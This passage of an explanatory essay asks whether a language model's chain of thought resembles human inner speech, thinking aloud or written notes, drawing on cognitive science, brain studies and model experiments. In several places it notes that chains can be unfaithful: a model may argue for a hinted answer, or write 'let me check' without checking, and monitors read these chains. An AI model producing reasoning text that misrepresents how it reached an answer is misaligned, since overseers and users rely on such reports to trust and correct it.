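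The researchers also checked whether their choice of tasks had been lucky. They compared their 50 results with random sets of 50 from 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without a chain. None of 100,000 random sets had a larger average drop. Psychology therefore seems useful for predicting where chains will cause trouble. The study mainly shows that people and models have similar difficulty on some tasks, and Liu and colleagues say they don't claim that people and models work in the same way.

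Their models all date from 2024, but more recent studies of other tasks also find that extra reasoning can hurt. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, longer reasoning helped with questions about what a speaker means but hurt on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that on tests of understanding other people's minds, models failed more often when they reasoned longer. Limiting the length of the reasoning reduced the problem, which suggests that length was part of the cause and not just a sign of harder questions. Newer models therefore share the general weakness, though these results don't show how they would do on letter strings or faces.

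### Tokens and seconds

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda and colleagues (2025) compared the length of a reasoning model's chains of thought with the time people took to respond in four areas of reasoning. Within each kind of task, people took longer on the problems for which the model wrote more. People also took longer overall on the kinds of task for which the model's chains were longer overall.

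This is good evidence that similar problems are hard for people and for the model, but much weaker evidence about how they solve them. Multiplying 47 by 86 takes more steps than multiplying 4 by 8, whether someone does it in words, on paper or with an abacus, so two different methods could produce the same pattern. Models have also learned from text in which people tend to write more about harder problems.

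The comparison also ignores the content of the chains. Replacing every word with a dot could leave the number of tokens unchanged, along with its relation to people's response times. The result therefore can't show that the wording of a chain resembles anything in a person's mind.

It also doesn't imply that people spend the time talking to themselves. Evelina Fedorenko, who led the research team according to the McGovern Institute, has also run brain-scanning studies that suggest people reason largely without their language network. The two findings are compatible, because a person could spend ten seconds on wordless steps while a model uses hundreds of tokens to write its steps out.

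The length of a chain doesn't always match a problem's difficulty, either. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes reasoning models that write tens or hundreds of times as much as ordinary models on trivial problems, with little benefit. This doesn't necessarily contradict De Varda and colleagues. Suppose a model writes 300 tokens to add 2 and 3, and 3,000 to solve a hard algebra problem. It has written more for the problem that people also find harder, but adults need less than a tenth as much time for 2 + 3 as for hard algebra.

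### A model imitating a student

In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) compared a model's words with 630 recorded remarks by ten university students who thought aloud while solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. The students had to work out how much of one substance a reaction needs or produces. The researchers told GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and produce the student's next remark. In one version it saw only the previous remark, and in the other it also saw the problem, the student's earlier entries and the software's feedback.

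The model's remarks were much longer than the students' and followed more smoothly from what came before. After one student said just "Two atoms", the model wrote that it would lay the problem out step by step, then gave a solution with several steps. It also produced a full solution after a student who was clearly stuck said "Let's get the second hint".

Borchers and colleagues scored how similar in meaning each of the model's remarks was to what the student said next. Identical remarks would score 1, and the average was only 0.16. Giving the model more information raised the average slightly, to 0.19, but also made the remarks even longer and smoother. A smaller model, WizardLM-2-7B, showed the same patterns.

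The model also overestimated the students. Given only the previous remark, it put their chance of getting the next step right at 69% on average, but they succeeded about 36% of the time. With the extra information, its average estimate rose to 83%. It was barely better than chance at predicting which steps a student would get right. Teachers who know a subject well can also overestimate beginners.

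Borchers and colleagues suggest that the model learned mainly from experts' polished solutions, which leave out hesitation and frustration. They also point out that a student can hold only a few things in mind while she talks, so she leaves sentences unfinished. She doesn't need to say everything, since the problem is on the screen and she can act on a thought by typing a number.

This is the only one of the direct comparisons that tests whether the wording is similar, and it finds little similarity. But GPT-4.1 was playing a student, not writing a chain of thought to solve a problem, and the instructions didn't tell it to be hesitant or brief. A reasoning model's chain might look more like the students' speech, because such chains are usually less tidy than finished solutions. To find out, researchers would have to give a reasoning model and people the same problems, then compare the model's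 chain with what the people said as they worked.

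## Arguments over whether a chain of thought is like inner thought

People and models find many of the same problems hard, but that doesn't show what a chain of thought does in a model. Some writers compare it to inner speech, and others say it isn't thought at all. It may be more like the notes a person makes on paper.

### Talk that no longer needs a listener

Vygotsky's account of how speech turns inward fits reasoning models fairly well. He thought that speech changes once the speaker is its only listener. Models learn to write from text meant for other people, but after reinforcement learning their chains of thought can become harder to follow, as those of DeepSeek's R1-Zero did.

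In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner recounts an old disagreement about what self-talk is for. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought young children's self-talk was a side effect of not yet understanding conversation, and that they would grow out of it. Vygotsky thought it helped them. A child learning to tie her shoes has to remember the order of the steps and keep her mind on the goal, and a rhyme about rabbit ears can help with both.

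People could disagree in a similar way about chains of thought, and each side would be right about some tasks. A model needs its chain to track cups through a long shuffle, but on easy science questions most of the text could be a by-product of training, much as Piaget thought children's self-talk was a by-product of immaturity.

The comparison with Vygotsky has two weaknesses. First, children's self-talk gets shorter and eventually becomes silent, whereas developers' training has made chains much longer. Coconut's training is a closer match because it replaces written steps with hidden ones a few at a time. Second, a child can see her shoe and want it tied before she knows any rhyme. Speech reorganises abilities she already has, but a model trained only on text has no such earlier stage.

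### A language model as one part of a larger system

To address this second weakness, Buckner suggests treating a language model as a counterpart of the human language faculty and connecting it to other networks that handle vision, memory and action. The model's text could then do for those networks what inner speech does for the rest of a person's mind. He thinks it is a mistake to ask whether a language model by itself is intelligent. A model trained only to predict text has no lasting memories, steady goals or imagination in which to try things out. If someone insults a chatbot, it may reply angrily, but if they delete the insult from the text, no trace of the anger remains.

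He borrows the philosopher Andy Clark's account of how inner speech might help. People can use words to label things so that they are easier to remember, to direct attention to the features that matter, and to keep a plan stable while carrying it out. They can also rearrange and improve the words themselves, as when someone silently drafts an answer to a difficult question.

One of Buckner's examples is Inner Monologue, a robot system that Google researchers described in 2022. In a simulated test, someone told it to move all the blocks into bowls of a different colour. It worked in a loop:

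1. One program described the scene in words, including where each block was.
2. A language model wrote down a goal for each block and then a single step, such as putting the yellow block in the blue bowl.
3. The robot attempted the step.
4. Another program reported in words whether the attempt had succeeded, and the language model read this before choosing the next step.

When the researchers made a block too heavy to lift and hinted at why the lift failed, the model proposed finding a lighter one. The text clearly affected what the robot did. But the programs needed words because they had no other way to share information, so their exchange resembles messages between crew members at least as much as one person's inner speech. It also fits the view of Fedorenko and colleagues that language is mainly for communication.

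Buckner also discusses Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method for exploring several lines of reasoning. In one test, GPT-4 had to make 24 from four numbers. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, it could subtract 9 from 13 to get 4, subtract 4 from 10 to get 6, and multiply the results. With Tree of Thoughts, the model proposed several first operations, rated whether each could still lead to 24, and continued only from the most promising. It solved 74% of the problems this way, compared with 7.3% without the method. Software outside the model tracked the options and selected which to pursue, so much of the improvement came from the search rather than the words the model wrote.

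Some of Buckner's evidence about people is weaker than he suggests. He cites the 1999 blue-wall experiment to show that inner speech helps people combine different kinds of information, but in later versions people could often do this while repeating speech. There is better evidence that inner speech helps people keep track of what to do next, which is roughly what the text does for the robot.

Buckner's proposal also applies less well to an ordinary chatbot, which may have no separate systems for its chain of thought to coordinate. A model that uses software tools fits the proposal better. His description of the language model as a narrow language faculty is also open to question, since a large model might develop separate parts for language and reasoning during training.

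### Learning about oneself from one's own words

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan compare chains of thought with people's reflections on their own minds. The comparison depends on what counts as introspection. They call a model's report about itself introspective if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped to cause it, whether or not the model is conscious.

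Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no way to do. They conclude that it was imitating how people describe writing poems. The description also mentioned adjusting the wording, which they say might make sense for a model that had first worked through a chain of thought.

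Comșa and Shanahan also asked an earlier model, Gemini Pro 1.0, about its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. At a low temperature, the model's reply was that the setting was probably low, because its recent responses had been consistent and focused. They count this as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature affected the model's text and the text affected its report. At a high temperature, the model's reply to the same question was that it did not directly have such a setting.

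Anyone else who read the responses could have made the same guess, so the model had no special access to its own workings. Comșa and Shanahan accept this because, on the view they adopt, people may learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's. Carruthers similarly suggests that people discover their judgements by hearing their own inner speech.

A chain of thought gives a model more of its own text to draw on when it reports what it did. If it tried one method, gave up and tried another, it can accurately report this later. But it may still be wrong about what led it to write those words, as Claude was when it explained how it had added two numbers. If Carruthers is right about people, they resemble models in this respect. But if Abigail and Evelyn were directly aware of their wordless thoughts, people have a kind of self-knowledge that a model can't get by rereading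 its chain of thought.

### From the brain to the limits of language models

The strongest denial that models think draws on the brain evidence. In 2024 Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues, including Fedorenko, published *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*. They distinguished formal competence, the knowledge of words and grammar, from functional competence, the ability to use language in the world, which often requires reasoning or knowledge of facts and people. They judged that models had become very good at formal competence but were still unreliable at functional competence.

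Mahowald and colleagues were judging models from before developers began training them to reason at length, so their judgement is now mainly of historical interest. Their distinction is still useful because fluent text remains poor evidence of good reasoning. They also suggested that a model with both kinds of competence might need separate mechanisms for them, as people seem to.

Benjamin Riley, who founded a venture called Cognitive Resonance, drew a much stronger conclusion in "Large Language Mistake", a 2025 essay for The Verge. His argument runs roughly as follows:

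1. People's thinking is largely independent of language, as brain scans and patients with aphasia show.
2. Large language models are models of language.
3. So making them larger and giving them more text won't make them intelligent.

Futurism reported the essay under the headline *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent*, which is a stronger claim than Riley's later summary of his position. He told critics that more linguistic data wouldn't be enough to produce all-knowing machines, which leaves open the possibility that other kinds of training might be enough.

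Riley's argument is most persuasive as a claim about what text leaves out. People write down what they want to tell others and omit what everyone knows or nobody can explain. He gives the example of riding a bicycle, which people learn by doing. If people often think without words, even a record of everything they have written would contain only part of their thinking.

The main difficulty is that "language" changes its meaning between the first two steps, from the brain system that produces and understands sentences to the text a model learns from. Brain scans show that the brain system does little reasoning, but they don't show what someone could learn from text. A student can learn geometry from a book and then solve problems without using her language network. Kean and colleagues similarly say that people who learn a concept from pictures needn't use their visual system to think with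 it.

In *The Larger Language Mistake*, the blogger rollofthedice2 develops this reply by starting from Fedorenko and colleagues' statement that language reflects the sophistication of human thought. rollofthedice2 argues that a reflection has to preserve some of the structure of what it reflects, so sentences can carry information about reasoning even if the brain handles language and reasoning in separate areas. For instance, being able to do a sum helps in predicting the last line of its worked solution.

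This shows that a model could learn to reason from text, but not that any model has. The blogger also cites a conversation in which Claude Opus 4.5 read a parody of a scientific paper that has "chicken" in place of its content words. Claude inferred that the original subject was probably image or video compression. But the parody is famous enough that Claude may have learned about it in training, so this single conversation is weak evidence.

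Riley's bicycle example is harder to dismiss, because a detailed description might tell a model what riding involves without giving it the skill. The same gap needn't exist for algebra, where people can write down every step. Thorbecke, in *The next AI race exposes the limits of language*, notes that people often cite Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer, as evidence of how much a mind can gain from language. But Keller could also touch, smell and move, so her example doesn't show what language can teach without a body.

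### Separate parts in a model trained on text

Riley also wrote that if you take language away from a language model, "you are left with literally nothing at all". If this means removing all the text, it is true but uninformative, since a brain would also do nothing without neural activity. A better test is to disrupt the parts of a model that handle grammar and see whether it can still reason.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, did this with six models. Fedorenko was again one of the researchers. They used 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of similar questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then scored every neuron, meaning one of the small units inside a model's layers:

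score = (activity on the original question − activity on the altered one) × (sensitivity of the answer to that neuron)

A neuron gets a large score only if it responds to the difference between the questions and affects the answer. For each task, the researchers selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores. Tasks of the same kind shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks of different kinds.

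The researchers then gave the selected neurons the activity they would have had on the altered question and measured how much worse the model did on other tasks.

| Neurons changed | Drop in accuracy on other tasks of the same kind | Drop on tasks of different kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

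When the researchers disrupted the language neurons, the models made grammatical mistakes but mostly kept their ability to reason. When they disrupted the neurons for physical reasoning, the models wrote well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions. This resembles the separation in people much more closely than the mixed results of AlKhamissi and colleagues' earlier study of language units did. It is also strong evidence against the idea that a system trained largely on text can contain only a language faculty.

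The match with the brain is less exact than the paper's summary implies. Han and colleagues group logic with arithmetic because they expect both to use the multiple demand network in people, but Kean and colleagues found that harder syllogisms didn't engage that network more than easier ones. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tasks haven't yet been tested in a brain scanner. Questions of the same kind also tend to share vocabulary, although Han and colleagues checked that this didn't explain all the overlap.

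The older model GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. In Nautilus' *Do We Think in Pictures, Words, or… Code?*, Fedorenko said that early models such as GPT-2 showed that fluent language can exist without much ability to think. She added that later models became much more capable, but that developers had also trained them on large amounts of code and often with goals other than predicting the next word.

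This gives Riley a partial defence. If a model reasons well partly because of code or reinforcement learning, its success doesn't show that ordinary prose would have been enough. But that success does count against his claim that language models only imitate the communicative side of language, and human brain anatomy was a poor guide to what such systems could learn to do. The six models in the study, from 2024 and early 2025, averaged above 80% on its tasks, and the leading models of late 2026 are considerably better at mathematics and programming.

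People can accept all this and still deny that models are intelligent. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) criticises the claim, made in a *Nature* commentary, that language models already have general intelligence because they can do such a wide range of things. He objects that this relies on functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. Better test scores can't settle whether functionalism is true, because they only measure what a system does.

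Han and colleagues' results also don't show that a chain of thought is a model's thinking. Their main tests measured which word or number the model would produce next, so the results are evidence of reasoning in hidden states. A model might reason in its hidden states and still write a chain that describes something else.

### Whether intermediate tokens deserve the name "thoughts"

In 2025 Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues urged researchers to stop calling intermediate tokens "thoughts" or "reasoning traces", arguing that the metaphor does harm. A reader who sees "Hmm" or "Wait, let me check that" may trust the answer more, although the model could have learned to produce these phrases without checking anything.

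Some of their evidence comes from small models trained to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a record of a standard search program exploring the maze, followed by the correct path. The records followed strict rules, so the researchers could check every step. Models trained on correct records sometimes found a correct path after writing an invalid record. Models trained on records from mazes other than the ones they were solving found paths about as well.

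The result shows that steps can help a model even if they have nothing to do with the problem, but it doesn't apply to every chain. These small models learned only about mazes, whereas a large model has learned what ordinary sentences mean in many contexts, or at least how people use them. For instance, the content of a step clearly mattered when Lanham and colleagues changed a percentage in an algebra chain.

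Kambhampati and colleagues make a stronger argument when they warn against trusting an answer because its chain looks like careful thought. But an unreliable chain could still resemble human thought. The shoppers who praised identical stockings were mistaken about their reasons, but few people would conclude that they weren't thinking.

### Working on paper

Kean and colleagues suggest how words can help people think without being what they think in. They say a person can use words to offload partial results, and that digits or diagrams can serve the same purpose. Nobody knows whether language is better for this than the alternatives.

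Someone who multiplies 47 by 86 on paper might write:

> 47 × 6 = 282
>
> 47 × 80 = 3,760
>
> 282 + 3,760 = 4,042

Many people need written notes to keep track of a multiplication, even though they do each step in their heads and the notes don't show how they knew that 7 × 6 is 42. A chain of thought can work in the same way, with each forward pass doing a little of the calculation and the text storing the result for later.

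This comparison explains several findings that are puzzling if a chain is a transcript of thinking. Rephrasing the chain made little difference to Lanham and colleagues' model, just as it makes little difference whether someone writes "282" or "two hundred and eighty-two". Meaningless symbols could replace words in Abstract Chain-of-Thought, much as people can make useful notes in a private code. Kean and colleagues point out that ordinary sentences are too vague and ambiguous to be ideal for formal reasoning. They cite research in which models did much better after software translated a problem into logical notation and passed it to a program that proves theorems.

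Notes can mislead for the same reason that chains of thought can. A student who copies her neighbour's answer but has to show her working may invent steps that lead to it. Those steps look like notes, but she wrote them for the teacher. A model that follows a hint and argues for the hinted answer produces something similar, though not necessarily with any intent to deceive.

The comparison fits less well with how a model depends on its text. A person can think for several minutes before writing anything and can do many sums without paper. A standard model can take only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to write. It also can't cross anything out, so a mistake stays in the text, and the model can only add a correction or ignore the mistake later.

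Even if a chain is like notes, it may still be part of a model's thinking. In 1998 Clark and the philosopher David Chalmers described a man with memory loss who relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory, and argued that the notebook is part of his mind. Comșa and Shanahan cite this work when they say that the line between internal and external can blur even in people. Anyone who accepts the notebook argument has good reason to say the same about a chain, at least when the model can't solve the problem without it. Those who reject that argument can say that the model thinks in hidden states and uses the text as an aid.

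The table compares a chain of thought with the other candidates on the four parts of the original comparison. Most entries describe typical cases, since people and models vary a lot from task to task.

| | Medium | Causal role | Completeness | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner speech | Words, sometimes abbreviated or faint | Helps people remember things and keep their place, but they can reason in many ways without it | Leaves out whatever produced the words | Usually the speaker, though people also rehearse what they will say to others |
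| Unsymbolized thought | No words or images that the person notices | Unclear, because the evidence comes from reports of experience | Has definite content but reveals nothing about the process underneath | None |
| Thinking aloud | Spoken words, some of them for thoughts in another form | Little effect on accuracy on average, but may hinder some insights | Covers what the person is attending to, not how it came to mind | An experimenter, though the person isn't supposed to explain |
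| Written notes | Words, digits, diagrams or a private code | Store results that the writer would otherwise have to remember | Contain only what the writer expects to need | The writer, and sometimes a teacher or colleague |
| Chain of thought | Tokens, mostly ordinary words | Necessary for some long problems, but makes little difference to many easy ones | Often leaves out steps and influences on the answer | The model's own later passes, and often users or monitors |
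| Hidden states | Lists of numbers, partly linked to words | Produce every token, including those in the chain | Hold far more than the text, but researchers can interpret only some of it | No reader, though later passes use them |
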